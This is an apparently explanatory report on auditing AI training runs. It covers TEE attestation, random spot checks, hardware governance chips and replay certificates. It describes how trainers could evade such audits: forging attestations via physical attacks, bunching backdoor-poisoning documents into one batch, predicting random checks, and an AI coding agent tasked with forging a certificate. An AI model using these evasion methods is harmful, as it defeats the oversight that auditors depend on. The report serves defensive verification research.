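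Hashing should therefore take up a smaller share of training time as models grow. Training Llama 3.1 405B on a record of 1,024 tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^15 operations, or six seconds on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 a second. An extra 2.4 milliseconds would add about 0.04% to that time. A faster multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by almost half in one test, but the version tested suits only public data because its running time depends on the contents of the records.

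These figures cover only the overhead of measuring and signing, not that of confidential computing itself, because the runs "without PAL\*M" also took place inside TDX with the GPU in confidential mode. Any slowdown from encryption, such as the 10–13% that Asad and Grunseid measured for training on eight GPUs, is additional.

The experiment was also very small compared with frontier training. If each record held the full 1,024 tokens, the GPT-2 run used about 590 million tokens and 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly a hundred million times as much compute. BookCorpus took up less than 6 of the virtual machine's 128 gigabytes of memory, so the team tested the method for oversized datasets on one that would have fitted. PAL\*M also assumes that the model fits on one GPU. Partial products from several machines can be multiplied into one hash for the whole dataset, but the paper leaves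 attestations of distributed training to future work.

A frontier run would be interrupted, so it would also need more than the single quote produced at the end of the seven-hour GPT-2 run. The trainer could attest to each stretch separately, starting each one from the checkpoint attested at the end of the last. PAL\*M's fine-tuning format is close to this, but it would also have to cover the optimiser's state, which is not among its listed inputs.

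### Checking an ordinary GPU at random

Many GPUs in use, such as NVIDIA's A100 (the generation before the H100), have no TEE. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep the compute-intensive calculations on an unprotected GPU and use a TEE on the CPU to check a random sample of them.

They apply this to the procedural claim that the trainer used differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. At each step, the software computes a separate gradient for every example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, averages them, and adds random noise. A number called ε measures the protection, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

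The noise makes models worse, so a company has a good reason to promise differential privacy, leave out the noise and sell the better model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the model reached 92% accuracy without differential privacy and 53% with ε = 2.

The TEE holds the official copy of the model and the random seeds, and each step then runs as follows:

1. The GPU takes the batch of examples that the seed prescribes, computes and shrinks the gradients, and sends their average to the TEE.
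2. The TEE makes a secret random choice. With a probability p, typically 10%, it selects the step for checking, which means computing the same average itself and comparing the two.
3. The TEE releases the seed for this step's noise. Both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model.

The GPU must commit to its answer before the TEE decides whether to check it and before anyone outside the TEE knows the noise. The checks run while training continues, and the TEE issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

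If the trainer forges M steps and each has a probability p of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 10%, that is 10% for one forged step, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. The CPU and GPU round numbers differently, so the TEE has to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest trainer could exploit. The TEE therefore adds up the discrepancies it finds and aborts the run if the total gets too large. For the GPT-2 models, this limits the total manipulation hidden in rounding to 9.5 times the largest gradient allowed in one step, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit.

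A few forged steps will often go unnoticed, so Ge and colleagues tested how much a trainer could gain from them. They forged gradients that pulled the private model towards one trained without privacy. With fifty forged steps, the gain was under one percentage point on every task but one, where it was about 2.3 points. With weaker privacy (ε = 8), forging 120 steps on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 72% to as much as 85%. The TEE would probably catch that many, but the team timed CIFAR-10 at checking rates of only 2% and 5%, because checking adds the most overhead there. At 2%, fifty forged steps escape detection more than a third of the time.

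In all of these attacks, the trainer wants a more accurate model. A trainer that wanted to expose one person's data could do much more harm with the same number of steps, and the paper's worst-case formula allows the privacy loss to grow by a factor of hundreds. The paper argues that a company would gain nothing from this, which is reasonable for a company but gives little assurance if the trainer has some other motive.

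Training entirely inside the CPU's trusted execution environment took 8 to 9 times as long as on the GPU for language tasks, and 20 times as long for CIFAR-10. With spot checks on 10% of steps, the language tasks took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on the GPU alone. These percentages don't include the cost of the checking machine, which used 64 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory to check one GPU.

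The experiments also show why the method won't scale far beyond small models. If the CPU takes about nine times as long as the GPU to run one step, checking a tenth of the steps keeps it busy nearly all the time. When the CPU had to check 15% of the steps, it began to fall behind, and the overhead for the largest models rose to 26–30%. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters. With a much larger model on thousands of GPUs, the CPUs could check only a tiny fraction of the steps.

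The same spot checks could in principle support a claim about data, since a gradient computed on undeclared books wouldn't match the one the TEE computes from the declared dataset. Ge and colleagues didn't test this. Their spot checks also benefit from differential privacy, which caps the size of every gradient. Without that cap, a few forged steps could change the model much more.

### Trusting the platform

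Some systems avoid the cost of a TEE by giving up some of its protection. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes AICert, from Mithril Security, the startup that worked with the Future of Life Institute on verifiable training. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most modern servers and laptops that records hashes of the software as the machine starts up. AICert combines these with hashes of the training settings, dataset and final weights in a proof file.

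A TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's memory or isolate the training program. It provides good evidence of what the machine loaded at the start, but Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens during training. AICert also supports only fine-tuning, inside a prebuilt software package based on the open-source tool Axolotl.

The AIBoMGen system uses no special hardware. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to an independent training platform, which runs the job, hashes everything and signs a record called an AI bill of materials. Producing this record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

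The platform's signature is useful only if the developer can't interfere with the job, so AIBoMGen accepts no code from its users. They can choose only from fixed workflows for classification and regression on tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suggest that a later version could run users' own code inside TEEs.

They also suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. That might suit a hospital or a bank that trains modest models on rented machines and doesn't mind the platform seeing its data, but a frontier developer would have to hand over what it wants to keep secret. If the developer ran the platform itself, it would be signing its own claims.

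### What a hash of secret code is worth

If a trainer uses PAL\*M, or something like it at full scale, and every check succeeds, the auditor knows that genuine chips in a known state loaded software with a particular hash. The auditor also knows which hashes that software reported for the dataset, the settings and the weights. This doesn't establish whether the dataset's hash reveals anything about its contents.

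Attestation can also support the claim that no data outside the hashed dataset influenced a model, which a trainer's own records can't support. The claim holds if the software starts from random weights and accepts only that dataset as input. The trainer may still have trained other models elsewhere.

But the auditor can't tell from a hash whether the software meets those conditions. The quote would still be valid if the program read every record, which produces the correct multiset hash, but trained on only half of them. It would also be valid if the program fetched extra books over the network, or if it ignored the dataset and returned weights already hidden in the software image.

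Duddu and colleagues make the same point about honest mistakes, noting that an attestation that a trainer used differential privacy doesn't show that the program implements it correctly. Their solution is an endorser, a trusted party that certifies which claims a given piece of software may attest to. In their prototype, the endorser's list is hard-coded in the auditor's program. PAL\*M also needs a trusted source of reference values for its software image, and somebody has to examine the image before its hash goes on the list.

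Attestation works well when the software is public, because anyone can read it, build it and compute the hash. AICert and AIBoMGen get some of the same benefit by running a fixed workflow that someone can review once for all users. But a frontier developer keeps its training code secret, so outsiders can't match its hash to any code they have read.

The developer could let a trusted inspector read the code in private and certify the hash. The inspector would have to understand a large and unusual program well enough to find a deliberately hidden flaw. Changing even one line changes the hash, so every fix to the code during a two-month run would need another review, probably at short notice.

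A public program wrapped around the secret one would reduce the amount of code to inspect. The outer program would fetch and hash the records, pass them to the secret training code, block that code's access to the network and the disk, and hash the weights at the end. Schnabl and colleagues confine the auditor's code in a similar way in their private tests. The auditor would then need to trust only the wrapper to know which data could have reached the training code, but still wouldn't know whether the code had used all of it. The secret code could also contain data of its own. Limiting the code to a few megabytes would keep out 810 gigabytes of finished weights but leave room for several books.

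## Large clusters, and trainers who own the hardware

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent machines and don't trust the people running them. Gloria Z explains that the designers mainly worried about software attacks, such as one by an administrator who controls the operating system. A rogue employee could also tamper with the chips, but locked cages and security cameras normally deter that.

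The roles reverse when a developer trains a model in its own data centre. The trainer already knows the data, the code and the weights, so the chip mainly has to hide the key that signs the attestations. With that key, the trainer could sign false statements about its own run. The trainer has the machines to itself for months, employs skilled engineers, and owns the cages and cameras that secure the hardware.

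PAL\*M and similar designs leave physical attacks out of their threat model, which describes the attackers a system should withstand. That is reasonable for the customer of a big cloud company, but in an audit of a trainer's own data centre, the most obvious suspect is the trainer, who has physical access to the machines. A trainer that rents its machines is easier to audit because it would need the operator's help to tamper with them. In an agreement between states, the trainer might even have influence over a chip maker, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

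### Leaks and forgeries

A TEE is supposed to prevent outsiders from reading its contents (secrecy) and from altering the computation or faking the signed statement about it (integrity).

If secrecy fails on a rented machine, the cloud company may be able to read the trainer's data and weights. This seriously harms the trainer, but the audit's result can still be correct. If integrity fails, the auditor may accept a signed statement about a run that never took place, which makes the audit worthless even though the trainer's data and weights stay secret.

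An attacker who can break a TEE's secrecy may also be able to break its integrity. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that existing TEEs keep attestation keys in protected memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can forge attestations. In Intel's SGX, for instance, a separate enclave holds the signing key. A separate Intel enclave also adds the final signature to PAL\*M's quotes.

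Leaks could also undermine random checks. In Ge and colleagues' scheme, a TEE secretly chooses which training steps to check. A trainer that could read the TEE's memory might be able to predict those choices and cheat only on the other steps.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

The most serious finding for auditors is TEE.fail, a physical attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere disclosed in October 2025. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), two earlier physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with an older type of memory. The new attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

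SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail works against both Intel's TDX and SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. They said it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers' forged TDX quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. PAL\*M combines TDX with an NVIDIA GPU, so a trainer with the researchers' abilities could presumably produce a valid-looking quote for any dataset.

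Neither Intel nor AMD plans to defend against this. Intel replied that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and says AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. According to the forum post, updating the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level software) can't repair Intel's memory encryption. An auditor should therefore expect the weakness to last as long as these machines stay in use.

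AMD has given the same answer to another finding. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes how an attacker with privileges and physical access could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD made an exception for a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, a separate processor that signs SEV-SNP's attestations. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the attack is outside the threat model, but the company released fixes as an extra layer of defence.

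Vendors generally fix flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an administrator break the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the notice in April 2026. AMD also fixed an older flaw, CVE-2024-56161, that threatened both secrecy and integrity. The attestation report shows whether a machine has that fix, so an auditor can reject machines without it.

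Software side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from indirect signs of what a program is doing, are a partial exception. *SNPeek* presents a toolkit that measures such leaks on SEV-SNP machines. According to the paper, AMD said the techniques demonstrated were already known, documented and out of scope, although its Zen 5 processors have new features intended to help. One of these features, Ciphertext Hiding, did not stop the TEE.fail attack.

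A security flaw complicates a training audit even when a fix exists, because nobody will repeat a long run on patched machines. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat machines with outdated firmware as insecure once a flaw is known. If the run ended before the fix, the auditor has to decide whether the trainer could have known about the flaw during the run.

### From one machine to one run

An auditor has to check many more claims for a large cluster than for a single server. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would fill 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. The auditor needs an attestation for the processors and GPUs in every server, and some assurance about the network cards and cables between them. It also needs to know that all these machines were working on the same run.

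One dishonest server could be enough to make a claim about the data false. If each of the 2,048 servers processed an equal share of the 15.6 trillion training tokens, one server would handle about 7.6 billion, enough for some 76,000 undeclared books of 100,000 tokens each. The dishonest server would send its gradients to the others, whose honest software would mix them into the model.

The machines could protect the run by checking one another. Before training starts, each machine verifies the attestations of the machines it will communicate with and agrees on encryption keys with them. It then accepts only messages encrypted with those keys, so an unattested machine can't join. The replacement for a broken machine has to go through the same procedure. But Guo and colleagues note that an attacker who obtains the key for one of these connections can impersonate the attested machine.

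An attestation also covers one virtual machine, not the whole server. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and use it for something else. Detecting that requires compute accounting, which means explaining how every chip was used.

### What encrypted links cost

A confidential cluster has to encrypt data whenever they leave a chip's package. Lee and colleagues studied this for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, by emulating the encryption in software. Asad and Grunseid used real encrypted links on the newer Blackwell generation, which encrypts traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between the GPUs in a server.

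| Training run | GPUs | Time compared with an unprotected run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), Hopper, emulated | 4 | 3.29× |
| GPT-2-XL, Hopper, emulated | 8 | 81.8× |
| GPT-2-XL with larger packets, Hopper, emulated | 2 | 1.62× |
| GPT-2-XL with the model split between GPUs, Hopper, emulated | 2 | 1.21× |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit, Blackwell | 8 | 1.13× |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit, Blackwell | 8 | 1.24× |
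| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, Blackwell | 8 | 1.11× |

The worst Hopper results are probably a poor guide to real training runs. For GPT-2-XL, each GPU processed just one example per step, so it did very little computing between gradient exchanges. Lee and colleagues compared their encryption software with a real H100 in confidential mode, and the running times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average. But they used a single GPU, so they couldn't test whether NVIDIA's own encryption between GPUs would be faster.

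On Blackwell, encrypted communication caused the entire slowdown, so how much a run slows down depends on how its designers divide the work among GPUs. Splitting every layer of the model across GPUs slows the run a lot because the GPUs must constantly exchange results. When Asad and Grunseid ran models that were already trained, giving each GPU a separate group of layers caused almost no slowdown, because the GPUs exchanged much less.

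Encryption slowed the 8-bit run more because that run spent a larger share of each step on communication. But it isn't a good guide to well-tuned 8-bit training, since it was slower than the 16-bit run even without encryption.

Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and precise timers because they could leak information. Engineers would therefore be unable to use these tools to find out why a run is slow.

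It is still unknown how much confidential mode slows communication between servers. In ordinary clusters, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell machines that Asad and Grunseid tested. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. In this mode, each GPU can exchange only about 10 gigabytes per second with its CPU.

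A rough calculation suggests this could matter a great deal. Suppose 128 GPUs share one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters. Each GPU then holds about 6.3 gigabytes of gradients, and to combine them with the other copies' gradients it must send about 12.7 gigabytes and receive the same amount. At 10 gigabytes per second this would take one to three seconds, depending on whether data can flow both ways at full speed, while a whole step in the Llama example lasts about six seconds. Software could hide some of the delay by communicating while the GPUs compute, but a slowdown well above 13% seems possible.

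Newer hardware may remove the detour. A standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine include a GPU and a network card inside its protected area, so they could exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid say their Blackwell system doesn't yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. Answering a question after an undated talk, *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, who directs the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, said the standards and software for models that span many accelerators were still in progress.

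### Integrity without secrecy

If the trainer owns the machines, the auditor doesn't need a TEE that hides the trainer's data from the trainer. Guo and colleagues propose a simpler environment called an exclave, which protects the integrity of a computation but lets the operator read everything in it. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor where ordinary software can't reach it. A side channel that leaks the contents of the exclave's memory therefore doesn't help anyone forge an attestation.

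Guo and colleagues designed exclaves for federated learning. Suppose two hospitals and a company train a shared model this way, without pooling their data:

1. Each hospital commits to its dataset with a salted Merkle root. The exclave checks each block of data against that root when it reads it.
2. A hospital's exclave trains the model on the local data. The security processor signs a record containing hashes of the code, the incoming model, the dataset and the updated model.
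3. Another exclave adds noise to the update to protect the patients and produces its own record.
4. The company's exclave combines the updates from both hospitals, again with a signed record, and the next round begins.
5. An auditor connects the records wherever the output hash of one matches the input hash of another. The result is a graph that should lead from the finished model back to the datasets.

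If a hospital doesn't add the noise, its training record connects directly to the company's record and the graph has the wrong shape. If the company leaves out a hospital's update, a connection is missing. The auditor can detect both problems without seeing any patient data, but still needs a list of approved code.

The system reduced training speed by less than 12% compared with unprotected training. But a true exclave needs firmware changes that only AMD can make, so the prototype used a virtual TPM, a software version of the security component that AICert relies on. Guo and colleagues say the virtual TPM performs similarly but is slightly less secure.

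The same kind of graph could link a cluster's servers into one run, but it would be enormous. Participants in federated learning exchange updates once per round, whereas the servers in a data centre combine gradients every few seconds. If 2,048 servers each signed a record at each of about a million steps, the auditor would have to connect about two billion records. The servers would also have to hash gigabytes of gradients at every step. A practical version would probably need one record to cover a long stretch of training on many servers, and those servers would again need secure connections between them.

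Exclaves don't solve the physical problem either. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody will extract the signing key from the security processor, because doing so takes too much money and expertise. AMD's notice about its own security processor is a reason for some caution about that assumption, even though AMD has released fixes.

### More vendors, more guards, or more open chips

Schnabl and colleagues' idea of running a private test on several vendors' TEEs is harder to apply to training. Repeating a $50 million run on another vendor's chips would roughly double the bill. The chips would also round numbers differently, so the two runs would end with different weights and the auditor couldn't simply compare hashes.

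An auditor could ask for signatures from different vendors on the same machine, such as Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. If the signatures were independent, a forger would have to defeat both. They currently aren't, since TEE.fail broke NVIDIA's attestation through the CPU.

Guarding the machines would address physical attacks more directly. If inspectors controlled access to the servers, the trainer could attack only through software, and vendors do try to fix software vulnerabilities. But a large cluster needs constant repairs, so inspectors would have to supervise every replacement of a chip or cable for months and be able to tell a repair from an attack. They would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the machines before the guarding began.

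Guards can't protect an auditor from a dishonest chip maker. Gloria Z considers this the hardest problem with TEEs. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generate or certify the keys in their chips, and anyone who can do that can in principle produce a valid attestation of anything without having the chip. Outsiders also can't inspect most of the design or manufacturing. An auditor might get permission to visit the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

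Gloria Z's preferred solution is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Cryptographic algorithms and the Linux operating system became public because parties that distrusted one another all depended on them, and Gloria Z hopes security chips will become public for the same reason. A chip could also derive its key from tiny, random variations in its silicon, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to choose the key.

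Open designs would make hidden backdoors harder to insert, but someone would still have to check that the finished chip matches the published design. Open designs also wouldn't stop physical attacks by themselves. TEE.fail succeeded even though Intel's and AMD's designs are secret. Gloria Z is still fairly optimistic, and argues that the many known security flaws are fixable and don't rule out the approach.

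### Chips built for the purpose

The most ambitious proposal is to design hardware on the assumption that its owner is hostile. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called flexHEG, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with all of its memory and a small extra computer called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it.

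If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Putting the memory inside the enclosure matters because current TEEs usually leave the CPU's main memory outside the protected package.

The guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their signed records into a single statement, for example that a model's training took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number to the auditor. The combined records could also support the claim that a particular set of chips had never trained any model above a certain size, which a record of one run can't do. States could go further and have the processors enforce rules, such as refusing to continue a large run without a safety test.

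Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but warn that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. They want the design to be open source and the supply chain monitored, so that rival states could trust the result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all of the AI chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

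Ansari used published research to rate the feasibility of twenty hardware-based methods of governing AI. Physical inspection can be deployed now. Remote attestation on commercial TEEs is a near-term prospect, needing engineering but no basic research. TEEs reliable enough to verify AI training for a regulator or a treaty still need research and development, as do flexHEGs. Cryptographic locks that would require several parties to approve a training run are speculative.

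The rating for TEEs rests partly on a limitation that no longer holds. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential GPUs didn't support work on several GPUs at once, relying on a year-old claim by Petrie and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid have since trained models confidentially on eight GPUs. The rating still seems right for a whole cluster, given the slow connections between servers and the physical attacks.

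Ansari also argues that hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Against companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to open and probe thousands of chips one by one.

That argument works better for compute limits than for claims about data. Hiding a large amount of computation may require tampering with many chips, but secretly training on a collection of books might require tampering with only one server. Evidence of tampering is also useful only if somebody inspects the right server.

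Purpose-built hardware will take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and co-authors that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Aarne also helped design flexHEGs, so the estimate comes from a supporter of the approach. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require such features in every advanced chip.

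## Recording a run and replaying parts of it

In an audit by replay, the trainer can use ordinary machines without special chips. The trainer keeps a training transcript and commits to each part of it during the run. Later, the auditor picks some stretches of the run, and someone repeats them from the recorded weights with the recorded code, data and seeds. If the resulting weights differ from the next recorded weights by more than small rounding differences, the record is false. Only the machines that do the replay have to be trustworthy, and there can be far fewer of them than training machines.

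### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea for two other purposes: proving that a company trained a model that someone else had copied, and checking the work of outside machines it had hired for part of a run. The trainer logs the starting weights, a list of the examples in each batch, and the weights at intervals during the run. The starting weights should come from a known random distribution. The auditor chooses some pairs of saved weights and redoes the training between them.

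*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) puts the test in one line. A log is valid if every recorded step i satisfies

d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε,

where θ_i stands for the weights before the step, x_i for the batch, g for the training update, d for a measure of distance, and ε for a small allowance for rounding.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training, because a forger who has only the finished weights must work backwards from them to a random start. But other researchers found ways to forge logs that pass the replay. Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) that nobody had yet fixed this weakness. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the weakness as unsolved, along with how to make such schemes practical for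 very large runs.

A data audit also has to handle a cheat with more resources than the thief Jia and colleagues considered. They assumed that the forger lacks the original seeds, and they worried only about forgeries that take less computation than training. A developer that wants to hide pirated books did train the model, so it has the seeds and every checkpoint, and it may be willing to do extra computation. It could look for harmless examples that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and list those in place of the books. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls this forgeability. Commitments during the run make it harder, because the trainer has to find the substitutes before it commits to the step.

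### How many steps to check

If an auditor checks each step with probability p, as in Ge and colleagues' spot checks, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that is 63% for 100 false steps and about 99% for 460. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, where a million steps cost $53 million, checking 1% of the steps means replaying 10,000 of them for about $530,000.

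In practice k may be smaller than the number of false steps. To replay a step, the auditor needs the weights from just before it, and saving 810 gigabytes after each of a million steps would take 810 petabytes. A trainer that saves a checkpoint every thousand steps needs only 810 terabytes, but the auditor then has to replay a thousand steps at a time. All the false steps within one stretch count as one toward k, so a trainer that puts its 100 false steps in the same stretch would face a 1% risk of detection instead of 63%.

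A cheat may not need many steps anyway. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models by adding malicious documents to their training data. The number of documents they needed stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, so the malicious documents made up a much smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest.

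Suppose a backdoor takes 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the trainer puts each one in a different step, replaying a random 1% of the steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But all 300 fit in a single batch of 16 million tokens, and if the trainer puts them there, the chance falls to 1%. The backdoor might work less well when its documents are concentrated in one step, but an auditor can't count on that. Replay is therefore good at catching a lot of undeclared data spread over much of the run, but poor at catching a small, concentrated addition.

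### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the storage problem by recording short fingerprints of every step and deciding at once whether to replay it. They want researchers to be able to prove what they trained on, so that others can compare results fairly. Their software runs alongside the training and writes a certificate. For each step, it does the following:

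1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimiser's state and the batch.
2. After the GPU has performed the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It computes a random number from a hash of these records and a secret. This number selects the step for a challenge with a set probability, which was 1% in the experiments.
4. If the step is selected, it restores the old state, repeats the declared update and compares the results. It also writes one randomly chosen weight into the certificate.
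5. It signs the record and switches to a new signing key.

Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an early record without redoing all the later ones. The weights at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, which stops the trainer from swapping in other weights between steps.

The declared update is a compiled program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch. The auditor sees the program's hash, and the software measures the program's size to limit how much data could be hidden in it.

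**The fingerprint of the weights.** Hashing every weight after every step would be slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the much smaller result. For example, if a row of weights is (3, 1, 4, 2) and Q is a single column of four halves, the product is half the sum of the weights, which is 5. If a cheat changes the first weight from 3 to 4, the product rises to 5.5, which reveals the change. To keep the product at 5, the cheat would also have to change another weight, for example by lowering the 1 to 0.

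If Q has l columns, a change to a row must affect at least l + 1 weights to leave the product unchanged. An auditor can also link the finished model to the certificate by multiplying the model's weights by the same Q and looking for the result in the chain.

Liu and Sharma tested whether a cheater who knew Q could change a model's output on chosen texts without changing the product or the model's normal behaviour. They used a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

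Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker. If a cheat finds a change that leaves the product the same, the only remaining check is of a single weight, chosen at random in a challenge. If Q has 20 columns and the cheat alters 21 of 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching that step is about one in ten billion. Ordinary training on undeclared data would change nearly all the weights and almost certainly alter the product, so the 1% figure is reasonable for that case. For a carefully designed change, the evidence comes from experiments.

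The software also hashes every sequence of L consecutive tokens in each batch. To check whether the model trained on a passage, an auditor hashes the passage in the same way and searches the certificate for those hashes. If they are there, the trainer declared the passage. If not, the passage was not in the declared data, and a trainer who secretly used it anyway risked being caught by the random challenges.

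The hash is a simple polynomial. If t_r is the token at position r, then

H_r = t_r·a^(L−1) + t_(r+1)·a^(L−2) + … + t_(r+L−1) (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. This is quick to compute, but it seems to give the data away. Two neighbouring hashes satisfy

H_(r+1) − a·H_r = t_(r+L) − t_r·a^L (mod p),

and the right-hand side depends on only two tokens. The largest test models had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so there are about ten billion possible pairs, and if p is much larger than that, usually only one pair fits. Anyone who knows a and p, which outsiders need in order to ask about a passage, could recover most of the text from a certificate that lists the hashes in order, as the paper's formulas do. Putting each value through an ordinary cryptographic hash would prevent this. People could still confirm a guess about a particular passage, which is the point of the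 query.

In Liu and Sharma's two-GPU tests, which trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, recording increased training time by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%. Training the largest model took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, while training Llama 3.1 405B took about 30 million times as much.

They compared their method with two others. Saving the full state at every step and replaying a sample was far slower. Choi and colleagues' statistical test, which looks for signs that the model has memorised the declared data, was reasonably fast but couldn't reliably detect added data. That makes sense, since a model can memorise all the declared data and other texts too.

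By checking 1% of steps, the new method caught nearly all substitutions, additions and omissions large enough to poison a model, and the detection rates matched the formula. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks.

### What the certificate relies on

The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so the audit needs a way to stop the trainer from faking them. In theory, the software could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The practical version instead uses an obfuscated virtual machine for speed. This is a program scrambled so that its user can't easily read its keys or change what it does. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't break it.

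If that assumption fails, the trainer could cheat without being caught. A trainer that extracted the secret behind the random draws could compute each draw before committing to the step. It would escape a challenge 99 times out of 100, and the other time it could reorder the batch and draw again, so it could cheat at every step. A trainer that extracted the signing keys could forge the whole certificate.

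Liu and Sharma asked Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers and months to try would also fail. A TEE would be harder to break, though perhaps not for a trainer who owns the machine.

The auditor also needs the complete initial state of the model and the optimiser. For a run from scratch, this reveals little, since the weights should be random. For fine-tuning, the trainer has to hand over the base model. Liu and Sharma assume that an auditor who has the initial state would notice if the trainer had hidden information in it. That may be optimistic, because weights from a secret earlier run aren't marked as such. However, an auditor could insist on generating the starting weights from a public seed.

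The auditor also needs the final weights to link the certificate to the finished model, so the method works best for models whose weights are public. If the weights are secret, someone the trainer trusts would have to do this part of the check.

### AFTUNE: replaying one block at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its secret model on their data. The customer never sees the weights and can't tell whether the company did all the training it charged for, used a weaker base model or inserted a backdoor. In AFTUNE, the company is the trainer, the customer is the auditor, and the replay runs in a TEE on the company's side.

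A large model and its optimiser state may not fit in a TEE's memory, so AFTUNE divides the run in two directions. A language model consists of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. During training, gradients travel back through the layers in the opposite direction. A block in AFTUNE covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. The trainer stores only what crosses a block's boundaries:

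- the results and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers at each step
- the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each group of steps.

The trainer sends the hashes of all this to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The TEE loads each one, checks the stored values against their hashes, repeats the calculations inside the block and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The customer learns only whether the block passed.

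The trainer computes the hashes itself and could hash false values. But each block's output is its neighbour's input, so a false value has to disagree with an honest calculation somewhere, unless the trainer falsifies everything back to the beginning. It can't change the two values there, because it must publish the hash of the base model before it has a contract with the customer, and the customer supplied the data. In an audit of secret data, a commitment to the dataset before the run could prevent the trainer from changing the data.

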